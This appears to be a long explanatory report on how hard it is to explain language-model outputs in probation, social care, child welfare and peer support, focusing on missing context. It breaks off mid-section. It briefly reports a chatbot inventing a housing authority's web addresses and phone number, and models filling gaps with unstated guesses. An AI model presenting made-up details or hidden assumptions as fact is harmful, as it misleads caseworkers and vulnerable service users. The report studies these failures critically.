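# The limits of explaining black-box language models in high-stakes human services

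## What does it mean to call a language model a black box in human services?

Human services support people with needs such as safety, housing, income, care or mental health. Providers include child welfare agencies, benefits advisers, peer supporters and crisis lines. Probation is partly a human service, because the officers who supervise people after a conviction also help them find housing, treatment and work. Caseworkers are the people who help or assess clients in these services, whatever their local job title. Service users are the people who receive the service or whom a decision concerns.

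Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now used in human services to write some records and answer some questions. People call such a model a black box because staff and service users can see what goes into it and what comes out, but not why it produced a given output. Many harmless tools, such as a phone's spelling correction, are also black boxes to most of their users, but the opacity matters in human services because a wrong output can harm people.

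Human services can harm people by intervening too much or too little. A child welfare agency may miss a danger to a child, or keep a family under scrutiny when there is no danger. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian agency that suspected its caseworkers stayed involved with some families longer than necessary, which burdens those families and takes time from others. A claimant who wrongly loses a benefit may lose a tenancy before any appeal succeeds. A person in crisis whom a service turns away may not try again. Probation decisions affect liberty, family life and employment, as McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*.

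Much of this work also relies on written records. Caseworkers at the Canadian agency write case notes about their discussions, the services they deliver and their observations of the family. In the first 30 days of ongoing service, they draw up a plan with the family, with objectives such as healthy conflict resolution between the parents. Later decisions build on these documents, so a wrong or missing sentence can cause harm long after the conversation.

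### Four kinds of use

Adoption has gone furthest in record-writing, at least in probation in England and Wales. Officers there use Justice Transcribe, a tool that transcribes their meetings with people under supervision and turns them into structured summaries. The tool is meant to give officers more time for work that contributes directly to public protection and rehabilitation, according to *Productivity improvement*, an October 2026 case study by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. Scottish Legal News reports in *England* (2026) that the tool was rolled out to all probation officers in February and March 2026. By mid-September it had summarised over 1.5 million meetings and reached more than 12,000 officers, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*.

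The widely reported saving of 450,000 staff hours a year from Justice Transcribe is a forecast. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) assumes a saving of about ten minutes per meeting and warns that the total does not account for variation in summary quality. Staff told the auditors that their records had improved, which is encouraging but weak evidence about omissions, the errors a busy reader is least likely to notice.

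The officer is the first to read such a summary and can check it against their memory of the meeting. Colleagues who later take over the case can't do this because they weren't there. Judges could be in the same position if a related tool now being piloted in the courts spreads, because it drafts interview notes that feed into pre-sentence reports. A wrong record mostly harms the person on probation, but it may harm a member of the public if the summary leaves out a threat.

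Such tools may also change what people say in an assessment. *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) describes a pilot at Swindon council in which the average conversation for a Care Act assessment (the statutory assessment of an adult's care needs) fell from 90 minutes to 30. The department presents this as time saved, which it may be, but people might also have mentioned something in the longer conversation that they leave out of the shorter one.

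Other tools advise caseworkers. Staff at Peterborough council built an assistant called Hey Geraldine from the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist, and it has answered over 1,200 questions from colleagues. The Department of Health and Social Care, which publicised it alongside new social care guidance for England, does not name the model behind it, so Hey Geraldine is a safer example of how such tools are used than of the technology behind them. Staff read its answers, which then affect the care of service users who may not know that anyone asked.

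A model can also recommend resources by matching a person to a hostel, a course or a clinic, though this use is less established. In 2025, the Independent Sentencing Review for England and Wales suggested an AI assistant that could connect people on probation with local housing, employment, education or mental health support. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues trace the idea partly to SherlockAI, a similar tool being trialled with people leaving prison. Depending on the design, either a caseworker or the service user reads the recommendation. In both cases, the service user makes a wasted journey if the hostel has no beds or does not accept people with their conviction.

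Finally, some tools talk to service users directly. Fred, a chatbot being piloted in London, Norfolk and North Kent, tells people on probation about their appointments, unpaid work and licence conditions (the rules a person must follow after release from prison). According to the Ministry of Justice, Fred makes no decisions about a sentence and does not discuss anything outside probation. But the person on probation is the only reader of its answers, and a wrong one could lead them to breach their licence conditions, which can mean a return to prison. The ministry quotes one person who left prison isolated, with addiction and mental health problems, and who said that having Fred to talk to "would have been a lifeline". This suggests that some people will bring such a tool needs that its designers excluded.

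Perron, Goldkind and colleagues (2025), in *Human services organizations and the responsible integration of AI*, propose that organisations judge each use by the sensitivity of the data, the professional oversight it requires and its possible effect on the client. Administrative tasks, whose outputs staff can check before anyone acts on them, tend to fall toward the lower end of the risk range, while treatment planning and AI-driven therapy without meaningful professional oversight fall toward the top. They would rule out a few uses, such as letting AI decide child welfare placements or benefits eligibility on its own.

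The scheme is sensible, but it counts summarisation among the safer tasks partly because a summary either captures the key points or misses them, so its accuracy is easy to evaluate. That is true only for a reader who knows what the key points were. A colleague who inherits the file a year later has only the summary, so they cannot tell whether it missed any.

### How a prompt becomes text

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers set the parameters through training, in which software runs the model over an enormous body of writing, compares its predictions with the words that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make those words more likely. Further training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer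 that people or automatic graders rate highly.

1. The tool assembles a prompt. For a meeting summary this might contain the developer's instructions, a template and the transcript. Some tools first search a collection of documents and add the passages they find, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation.
2. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers.
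3. The model passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer adjusts the numbers for a token in the light of the tokens around it, so that "discharge" near "hospital" ends up with different numbers from "discharge" near "debt".
4. From the result, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "He is currently living with his", it might give "mother" a high probability, "partner" a lower one and "barrister" almost none.
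5. The software picks a token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The loop continues until the model produces a marker for the end of the answer.

A language model generates text one token at a time, without checking it against the person it describes. Its information about a particular case comes from the prompt, including any documents that a search has added. Everything else comes from general patterns in its training. If the transcript does not mention where a man is living, the model can still produce a fluent phrase about his housing, because such phrases are common in its training text. The model also has no separate stage at which it records a reason for its answer. If a user asks for a reason, the model generates it in the same way as the answer.

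### Three sources of opacity

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity that keep people from seeing how systems such as spam filters and credit scoring work. The distinction also applies well to language models.

Sometimes the supplier withholds access. The developers of the leading commercial models treat even the number of parameters as a trade secret, as Perron and colleagues note, and intellectual property rights may prevent a probation service from learning how a system it has bought generates its outputs. Public bodies can also be slow to disclose. Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish accounts of how their algorithmic tools work. In the Ministry of Justice's 2026 progress report, the records for Justice Transcribe and Fred were still pending, though both tools were already in use with real people.

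Even people with full access to a language model can't follow its computation, because it is too large. Perron and colleagues sort case notes with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on their own secure server. Anyone can download such a model and inspect every parameter. But a caseworker who did so would not learn why a particular note was put in a particular category, because the calculation is spread across a vast number of parameters, none of which has a label such as "housing" or "risk".

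Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that language models are opaque both in practice and in principle. They are opaque in practice because even a competent engineer could not work through so many connections, and because a new version may replace the model before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. They are opaque in principle because training, rather than a human author, determined much of what the system does, so possibly no one can understand it. "In principle" is perhaps too strong, because one of the reasons Wood and Rebera give is that people may not yet know the relevant mathematics, which research could change.

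The remaining difficulty is that the reader may lack the technical expertise to judge what a model has done. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues write that probation practitioners may have to rely on outputs that they cannot fully explain or challenge, but that their organisation still expects them to defend. Conversely, an engineer who understands the model well may not know that a change of address matters in a particular case, and so may see nothing to investigate.

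These obstacles call for different remedies. A contract or law can force a supplier to disclose information, and training can help staff question what they read, but neither reduces the size of the computation. A service could obtain every document it asked for and train every officer, and still be unable to say why the model left a sentence out of a summary.

### What an explanation is, and what it is for

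Broadly, an explanation is anything shown to a person to account for a model's output, such as highlighted words in the input, a written reason or a list of factors. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output, but some explanations only sound reasonable.

Suppose a man on probation tells his officer he is back at Mark's place, and the tool writes that he is staying with a friend. When the officer asks why it used the word "friend", the model outputs the explanation that the man sounded relaxed about the arrangement. That could accurately describe the conversation even if the man's tone had no effect on the model's choice of word.

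Suppose also that Mark was the man's co-defendant, and that only his previous officer knew it. The summary now has a contextual gap, meaning a fact about the person, place or service that affects the right answer but that the model did not receive or did not use. Here, the model never received the fact. If the fact had instead been deep in a case file that the tool included in the prompt, the model would have received it but not used it, and the new officer would still read the same harmless sentence.

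People want explanations for at least two purposes, which call for different kinds of explanation. One is to help a worker catch an error before acting on it. The worker usually has a few minutes and some knowledge of the case, so a useful explanation points her to something she can check. It succeeds if she rejects more of the wrong outputs without rejecting the right ones. A page of accurate technical detail about the model probably wouldn't help her do this.

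The other purpose is to let an affected person contest a decision. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues treat this as part of due process: people on probation have a right to understand decisions that affect their rights and freedoms, to challenge them and to seek redress. To do this, they need the grounds of the decision in words they can follow, including any facts about them that it relied on, and they need to know who has the power to change it. Highlighted words in a transcript might help an officer but be of no use to the person on probation, particularly if that person reads with difficulty or speaks another language. A clear letter setting out the grounds might be more useful to that person, but it could arrive weeks too late for the officer to catch a mistake.

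The person affected by a decision is often the one who knows the fact missing from his record, but he can supply it and contest the decision only if somebody tells him what the record contains and that a model helped write it.

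## Why is missing context hard to see in an explanation?

Whether an explanation can reveal a missing fact depends on where the fact was lost. In the earlier example, a man told his officer he was back at Mark's place, and the summary called Mark a friend when Mark was a co-defendant. That harmless-sounding sentence could have arisen in several ways.

### Four kinds of contextual gap

Perhaps the previous officer knew who Mark was but never wrote it down, possibly because the whole team knew it at the time. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a paper about requests to AI assistants, people often leave out what seems obvious. If the same is true of case notes, the facts most familiar to a caseworker may be among the most likely to be missing from the file.

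Alternatively, the record contains the fact but the tool does not give it to the model. Mark's name could be in the court papers while the prompt contains only the transcript of the day's meeting. A tool that searches the file could also miss his name, because a search for housing information may not return a document about an offence.

In other cases, the court papers are in the prompt but the model does not use them.

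Lastly, the model may use a fact but make a wrong assumption about it. A tool that suggests referrals might interpret "back at Mark's place" as settled housing and leave out the housing service, when the man can only stay on Mark's sofa until the end of the week. Such assumptions often take the place of a fact the model was never given.

An explanation can contain the missing fact only if the model received it. If the court papers were in the prompt, a faithful explanation could show that they had no effect on the summary, and the officer could then open them. It could also state the assumption about settled housing, which she could check with the man. But if nobody recorded who Mark was, or the tool left the court papers out of the prompt, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the summary cannot give her that information. It can only show what the model relied on, so that someone who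 already knows who Mark is can see that this played no part in the summary.

Even when the model received the fact, an explanation has to pick it out from everything else the model didn't use. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) compared 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with clinicians' summaries of the same admissions. A language model labelled 63.5% of the sentences as having no counterpart in the summary, though its labels agreed only moderately with those of clinicians. Most of a record rightly stays out of its summary, so a full list of what a model ignored would mostly contain things it was right to ignore.

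### The formal argument

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes mathematically what an explanation can add to a decision. A model computes an output, ŷ, from some facts about a case, x_AI. An explanation method then computes an explanation, z, from x_AI and ŷ. The person who decides may know other facts, x_H, that the model lacks, as when a doctor can see the patient. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), an experiment on prompting people to think about such facts, calls them "unobservables".

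In the probation case, x_AI is the transcript and anything else in the prompt, ŷ is the summary, and x_H includes the fact that Mark was a co-defendant. Now hold the model and the explanation method fixed. Since z depends only on x_AI and ŷ, and ŷ depends only on x_AI, it follows that

P(z | x_AI, x_H) = P(z | x_AI)

Once we know the model's input, we can't learn anything more from the explanation about facts the input left out. Suppose two men have identical transcripts, but one is staying with a co-defendant called Mark and the other with a cousin called Mark. The tool gives the same explanation for both, so a reader can't tell from it which man is staying with the co-defendant.

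Guo and colleagues prove a further result about how useful an explanation can be. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of facts goes with each outcome, updates her beliefs correctly and always picks the action with the best expected result. Write R(V) for the average result she achieves with information V, and x for all the facts, x_AI and x_H together. Then

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ) = R(x)

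The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one piece of information from another without observing anything new, the derived piece cannot be more useful than the original. The ideal decision-maker could compute z from x and ŷ, so receiving z cannot improve her decisions. It cannot make them worse either, because she can ignore it. The same reasoning applies to ŷ, which she could compute from x. Such a derived signal is called a "garbling" of its source.

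The independence result assumes that nothing specific to the case enters after the prompt. If the developer had trained the model on this man's own file, its parameters could carry Mark's history into the output. The explanation method must also not look anything up. A tool that searches the court papers while it writes its reasons might well find the missing fact, but the search would have supplied it. Guo and colleagues treat the explanation as fully determined by its inputs. A language model's written reasons vary from one run to the next, but the result still holds because this variation is unrelated to who Mark is.

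The words "once we know the model's input" also matter, because a reader can sometimes use an explanation to guess at a fact the model lacked. If the explanation mentions a client's rural address, for example, the reader can infer that the client is more likely to own a car. But the address was already in the input, so anyone who had read the input could have made the same guess.

### A worked example

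Suppose a tool recommends food pantries, and a recommendation succeeds if the client comes home with enough food for the week. Pantry A has more food but is far away. Recommending it succeeds for 90% of clients with a car and 20% of those without. Pantry B is nearer, and recommending it succeeds for 60% of both groups. The prompt does not mention whether the client has a car.

The model assumes that 90% of clients have a car, in which case A would succeed 83% of the time, so it picks A. But if only 40% of this agency's clients have cars, A succeeds only 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20%, or 48%, of the time, which is worse than B. A caseworker who first asked clients whether they had a car could send drivers to A and everyone else to B, and would succeed 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60%, or 72%, of the time.

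| What happens | Success if 90% of clients have cars | Success if 40% have cars |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes to A | 83% | 48% |
| Everyone goes to B | 60% | 60% |
| The caseworker asks about the car, then chooses | 87% | 72% |

The tool's stated reason is that A has more food, which is true whether or not the client has a car. A careful caseworker might call the pantry, confirm that A does have more food, and send a client without a car on a journey that will probably fail. The reason could even be faithful, in that the model would have picked B if A had been short of food. It still would not help the caseworker detect the error, which is the assumption that the client has a car.

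If the tool doesn't ask whether a client has a car, A is the better recommendation only when more than about 57% of clients have one. At an agency where 90% drive, asking raises the success rate only from 83% to 87%, so a developer who tested the tool there might reasonably leave the question out. At the agency where 40% drive, asking raises the success rate by 24 percentage points. Half of that gain would come from knowing the correct proportion and sending everyone to B, and the other half from knowing whether the individual client has a car. The second half is the value of the caseworker's extra information, which researchers can also estimate from real decisions.

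If the tool had instead written "A has more food, assuming the client can drive there", a caseworker who knew that her client had no car would have chosen B. The explanation would still have contained no information about whether this client had a car, but it would have shown the caseworker which of the things she knew was relevant.

### What the argument leaves open

Explanations can still help caseworkers because, unlike an ideal decision-maker, they may not have absorbed the model's whole input. A caseworker may have ten minutes to read a 300-page file, and an explanation that directs her to the court papers on page 212 could be very valuable even though those papers were already in the file. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people who extract only part of the information in the facts may find that information easier to use when an explanation highlights it.

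Some of the benefit of an explanation may have little to do with its content. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a model's prediction. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the prediction raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by about 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. Perhaps any highlighting made people reread the review or made them more willing to follow the model. Neither effect would help much when a fact is missing from the text.

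An explanation can also pass on general knowledge. The ideal reader already knows how facts relate to outcomes, but a new caseworker may not know that A is hard to reach without a car, and a language model may have learned many such patterns in training. The statement "Clients without a car often miss appointments at A" contains no information about this client, but it could prompt the caseworker to ask the client how she would get there. However, the caseworker may mistake the statement for a finding about this client.

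An explanation helps a reader notice missing context only if the reader already knows the missing fact. The previous officer would see at once that something was wrong with an explanation that the man "has a supportive friend to stay with", while the new officer would find it reassuring. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They argue that an explanation can help any reader understand how a model decides, but that it can help readers understand where the model is wrong only if they have some knowledge or intuition about the task itself.

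In their experiments, participants were more likely to agree with the model when the researchers had removed the cues that let people use their own intuitions. They were also more likely to agree when the explanation matched those intuitions. This is a worry in the pantry case because "A has more food" matches almost anyone's idea of a good pantry.

A caseworker might also learn from experience what the tool misses. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) describes repeated decisions in which a machine makes recommendations and a person with private information must learn how to interpret them. That learning requires feedback, which human services often lack. A client who could not get to the pantry may not come back, and the caseworker may never find out why.

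### Named factors and free text

A missing fact is easier to notice when a model uses a fixed list of named factors. A predictive risk score, for example, is a statistical model's estimate of the chance of a defined outcome, such as eviction. Suppose the score uses twelve factors, including rent arrears and income, and the screen shows all twelve for every client. A caseworker can read the list and see that domestic abuse is not on it. Because the list never changes, she has to notice this only once and can then allow for it in every case.

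A language model that reads case notes has no such list. Its input differs for every client, and any phrase in the notes could affect the output. A short written reason might mention two considerations out of dozens. If it does not mention a car, the model may have received no information about one, or it may have ignored that information or given it too little weight to mention. To spot missing context, the caseworker has to compare the explanation with her own idea of everything that might matter for each client.

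Even a fixed list is of limited help, because people are poor at noticing what it lacks. *Fault trees*, a 1978 study, tested diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into categories. People were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Psychologists call this general tendency omission neglect. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) describes it as difficult to overcome, although people are more sensitive to omissions in some circumstances.

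In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people in the United States whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another. Some read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Others read the neutral point and only one side's arguments. People who read one side rated their information just as adequate as those who read both sides did, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also slightly more confident, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65.

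The missing arguments affected people's recommendations. Those who had read only the case for merging were 33 percentage points more likely than the full group to recommend it. When some participants later read the other side, most kept their original recommendation. The participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of the school, whereas an experienced caseworker has a sense of what an assessment usually covers. But a newer caseworker, or an experienced one covering an unfamiliar area, may be closer to the participants' position and could easily take a coherent set of reasons for a decision to be all the reasons there are.

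### Why fluent text makes gaps harder to see

When a question about transport goes unanswered on a paper form, the empty box shows that the information is missing. A language model can fill the same gap with a guess that reads as smoothly as a fact. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) divides the information a task requires into what the user states and what remains unstated, such as assumptions and local conventions. The assistant has to ask for the unstated part or estimate it. If it estimates, the reader may never learn that the answer contains an estimate.

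*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts missing context with ambiguity. A reader can find the competing meanings of an ambiguous request in its wording. But a request that lacks a necessary fact "leaves no such trace", and a model can answer it confidently by assuming a likely value for that fact without saying so. An assumption made early in a conversation then affects every later turn.

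The tests suggest that models often detect that something is missing but underestimate how much. In logic puzzles with missing facts, models almost never classified the puzzle as complete, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. In the longer tasks, models often stopped asking questions before they had enough information to determine the answer.

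When a model guesses without saying so, it is also often right. Huang and colleagues gave a mid-sized open model medical questions with only the initial information about the patient, and told it to answer without asking for more. It got between 58% and 69% right, depending on the set of questions, against 86% to 91% with the full information. Despite this serious drop, a person who saw only the answers would find most of them correct and might conclude that the model had the information it needed.

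Models could warn the reader about missing context by asking a question, but at least until recently they rarely did so unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on factual questions, many of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the majority of the ambiguous ones, though they also wrongly flagged many clear ones. When simply given the question, the models typically answered directly more than 95% of the time. The exact rates may not carry over to newer models, since those tested were of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation, or to needs assessments, which are very different from trivia questions.

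When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt, the models asked for clarification even less often. A human services tool that retrieves documents from a case file works in a similar way. The documents should make its answers more accurate on average, but they might also make it less likely to ask about a fact that none of them contains.

Summaries can also leave out context. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation of 147 AI-written summaries of medical records, in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations (statements the record does not support). Omissions are also harder to detect, because a reader can check each statement in a summary against the record but has no list of what the summary should have included but didn't.

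AI checkers also have trouble noticing missing context. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They then had language models score the notes against the transcript, using eight checker designs, and measured how often the flawed copy scored below the accurate one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for additions and alterations, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

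Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI evaluation, think automated checkers miss omissions because an omission leaves no text to point at. Detection improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, their two versions of this method caught only about 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. They also cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. The weakness may therefore be particular to machines, in which case a knowledgeable person reviewing the note may catch omissions that a checker misses.

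Explanations of a summary have the same problem, because they usually account for the sentences it contains. An officer who doubts the word "friend" can ask the tool why it is there. If the man also made a threat and the summary leaves it out, a colleague who was not at the meeting has no sentence to ask about. Listing the facts in the transcript might recover the threat, but it would not reveal who Mark was, because nobody mentioned that in the meeting.

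## What context have language models missed in social care, child welfare and peer support?

Few researchers have compared a language model's output with the facts of real cases in human services. Much of the evidence comes from workers who describe what a tool missed, or what they expect one to miss. It is therefore a better guide to which kinds of context models miss than to how often they miss it.

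### Local knowledge in peer support

Peer specialists support people with mental health conditions or addictions, and have lived through similar problems. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 16 peer specialists and 10 service users at a peer-run organisation in New Jersey. The organisation was considering a language model that would recommend wellness activities, community resources and government benefits. Participants looked at comic strips of such a system in use and discussed what might go well, what might go wrong and how to prevent it.

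The participants did not try out the system, and the comic strips came with a few sample risks that may have influenced their answers. Most of their examples are predictions, partly informed by experience with general chatbots. Nobody measured how often a model would make these mistakes.

Several predictions were about everyday practicalities. One peer specialist said models recommend services in another town when there are "no bus routes". Another said models assume a middle-class client, but some service users don't have a phone to call a service. A third pointed out that advice to sleep eight hours is useless to someone worried about where they will sleep that night.

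In these examples the model probably never receives the fact and fills in something typical instead, as in the pantry example. "Call the clinic to make an appointment" looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know the client has no phone. The missing bus is easier to spot, because a colleague who knows the area could see the problem from the recommendation alone.

Other facts may never be recorded. Eligibility for help often depends on income, savings or criminal history, and one peer specialist doubted that clients would disclose felony convictions. A model could then recommend a housing programme that excludes people with such convictions, and the problem would not be apparent from the recommendation or an explanation of it.

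Participants also expected that models would use medical language. Peer support avoids words such as "patient" and "compliance" and prefers "service user" and "choice", because peers do not treat people or claim authority over them. Without this context about the service, a model describes mental health support as if it were clinical, and any peer specialist would notice the wrong words at once.

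A clinical assumption can also cause harm that is harder to notice. One peer specialist worried that a model would give the most weight to a mistaken diagnosis in someone's record and choose resources to match. The resulting list might look normal. A faithful explanation could help here by showing that the list depended on the diagnosis, which the service user might know was wrong.

Peng and colleagues argue that the peer specialist would get the blame for such errors. Clients tend to trust a new tool because a peer they already trust introduced it, so a bad recommendation can damage their trust in both the tool and the peer. Peer specialists often have no clinical credentials to support their credibility when that happens. If the client stops coming, the service also loses the person most likely to report that the recommendation failed.

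One participant reported asking a model for a housing authority's contact details and receiving two wrong web addresses, a street address that did not seem to exist and an inactive phone number. The model apparently lacked the correct details and made some up. The answer looked plausible, but a web search and a phone call showed that it was wrong. Checking whether a service suits a particular client usually takes longer.

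Participants saw benefits too. One service user said a Google search gives too many choices, and another wanted to type in a need and get a focused list of options. Peer specialists liked the idea of turning an hour of scattered conversation into a short summary and a checklist. Before the workshops, the organisation had committed to exploring the technology, so the discussions were better suited to improving a tool than to deciding whether to have one.

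### Workers' own cases

In *Empowering Social Service with AI*, Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025) let practitioners try a prototype on cases they knew. The researchers, most of them at the National University of Singapore, worked with two agencies in an unnamed Southeast Asian country. In November 2023, 27 practitioners helped design the tool in workshops. In May 2024, 24 others from a family service agency tried it in small groups, using anonymised files from recent clients. The files ranged from rough notes to complete reports. The tool used GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, to turn them into a formal report, an assessment of risks or strengths, or a plan for working with the client.

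The most serious failure was in a case of family conflict. The tool's assessment left out the risk of violence, and the worker asked, "Where is the violence?" Another worker said the tool had not properly highlighted safety risks. This agency puts such risks at the front of every assessment.

Tan and colleagues do not report what the worker had entered. If the notes described the violence, the model received the fact and did not use it. But the worker may have known the case so well that they left the violence out of the notes, in which case the model never received it. An explanation could have revealed the model's omission only if the notes described the violence.

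The agency's assessments usually began with safety, so even a colleague who had never met the family might notice that this one did not. However, they could not tell from the assessment whether the tool had missed a risk or there was no risk to report.

Other failures would have been much harder for a colleague to spot:

- The tool recommended a family therapy workshop to a client who, as the worker knew, was reluctant to accept outside help.
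- It recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change patterns of thought and behaviour, to a client who in the worker's judgement lacked the intellectual capacity to benefit from it.

Both recommendations could be reasonable responses to the client's problem, so someone who did not know the client would have no reason to question them. Again, the study does not establish whether the notes contained the decisive fact. Asking the tool for its reasons might have produced a sound explanation of why family therapy helps families in conflict, but nobody had doubted that it does.

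In another example, a senior worker said they could judge which local parenting workshop would suit a particular client because they knew how the workshops were structured. Case files probably don't contain this information, because it concerns the services rather than the client, so a model given the client's whole file would still lack it.

Errors were probably easier to catch in the sessions than they would be at work, because the practitioners had chosen clients they knew and the researchers had asked them to look for weaknesses. Nobody counted the errors or followed up the clients. More recent models may be better at using what is in a file, but they still can't use facts that are missing from it.

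The practitioners were mostly positive about the tool. Several said they could copy its reports straight into their records, and newer workers found that it gave them somewhere to start. One worker said a generated assessment had raised things they should probably look into, so the tool could also reveal gaps in a worker's thinking. Supervisors thought its lists of questions would be useful when discussing cases with junior staff. But senior staff worried that junior workers would not recognise a poor answer, so the workers who gain most from the tool's suggestions may be the least able to see what it has left out.

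### Measured errors in child welfare notes

Moon and colleagues counted a model's errors on real case notes, which is a rarer kind of evidence. The Canadian agency wanted to understand why some families stayed involved with it for so long. Each family's service plan lists activities, such as attending a treatment programme. If a model could find the case notes that showed work on these activities, staff could see whether a case was progressing.

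The researchers had 52,748 notes from 720 families. They used topic models, which group texts with similar content, to find themes that the plans and notes shared. For the test, they chose 100 families with about 6,000 notes in total, taking 25 families from each quarter of the range of case lengths. They used the plans' activities rather than their broader objectives because activities set out concrete steps and so seemed likely to be better for tracking progress.

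For each comparison, the researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 one note and one activity. They told it to summarise the note, then answer yes or no on whether the summary showed progress on the activity. They ran the model offline to protect the families' data. The first author labelled all the notes by hand and consulted two co-authors who work at the agency about the unclear ones.

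| Length of case | Agreement with human labels | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

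κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the shortest cases, the model and the labeller would have agreed about half the time by chance. They actually agreed 80% of the time, about 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which gives a kappa of about 0.6.

Moon and colleagues conclude that the model did worse on longer, more complex cases, though it did slightly better on the longest quarter of cases than on the next-longest quarter. As cases grew longer, the model marked more irrelevant notes as relevant, but it did not miss more of the relevant ones. The published rates imply that about a fifth of the notes it marked as relevant in the shortest cases were irrelevant, compared with about a third in the longest. A manager relying on these labels could think that a family was still working through its plan when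 its problems had changed.

In long cases, new problems can arise that the plan doesn't cover. For example, a plan might aim to improve communication between a parent and child when the parent is suddenly put under house arrest and can't visit. The caseworker's notes then concern the arrest. The model often marked notes about such new problems as relevant to the old plan.

### Where the child welfare model went wrong

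Some errors arose because the researchers had replaced people's names in the notes with placeholders to protect privacy. When an activity required a particular parent to do something, the model counted a note about anyone doing it. But the labeller could usually work out who was who from pronouns and other details, so the notes still contained clues that the model did not use.

Other errors came from wrong assumptions about language. "Safety plan" and "support system" have specific meanings in child welfare, but the model treated almost any mention of safety or support as relevant. An experienced caseworker would probably see the mistake by reading the note, but no reader could see it from the answer "yes" alone.

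The model also missed notes because it did not recognise local abbreviations. According to one note, a client was in a hospital, identified by its initials, and had been "put on a Form 1". In Ontario, doctors use this form to have someone held for a psychiatric assessment, so the note was relevant to an activity about mental health services. Caseworkers know what the form is for and have no reason to explain it in their notes. A larger model's training data might cover Form 1, but it is less likely to include the initials of every local service.

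The model also missed context because it was shown one note at a time. In one case, a parent was supposed to demonstrate suitable ways of interacting with her children but kept cancelling visits. The first few cancellations looked harmless, since parents often have to reschedule. The agency's staff agreed that the cancellations were relevant to the activity only after there had been several. The earlier ones were in the file but not in the prompt, so even a perfect explanation of the model's answer about the latest cancellation could not have revealed the pattern.

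Some cases had no clear right answer. One plan said the agency would engage two separated parents in working with a family mediator. The parents were often in conflict, and the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them to arrange visits. The co-authors from the agency said management might not count this as progress on the plan, because mediating is not a caseworker's job. But caseworkers often do extra work to build a relationship with a family, so it could also count. The answer depends on what the agency thinks a caseworker should do, so more facts about the family would not settle it.

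The error rates are harder to interpret because one person produced most of the labels, and Moon and colleagues do not report how often a second person, labelling independently, would have agreed. Two caseworkers might have disagreed about many of the notes counted as model errors. The results also come from one small model at one agency, and the researchers were not trying to build the best possible tracker.

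The agency's staff still saw value in the approach. Using the themes and the hand-made labels, the researchers found that notes in the longest cases drifted from the service plan as new health, drug and legal problems arose. The staff suggested that a future tool might detect this drift and prompt caseworkers to revisit a family's goals. The model in this study would have been poorly suited to that task because it tended to mark the new problems as progress on the old plan.

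### Different readers, different omissions

Caseworkers may also disagree about what a summary should contain. In *Designing LLM-Based Support for Homelessness Caseworkers*, Nelson, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked caseworkers at a homelessness organisation to summarise case notes, hoping to collect ideal examples of what a model should write. But the caseworkers wanted different things from a summary.

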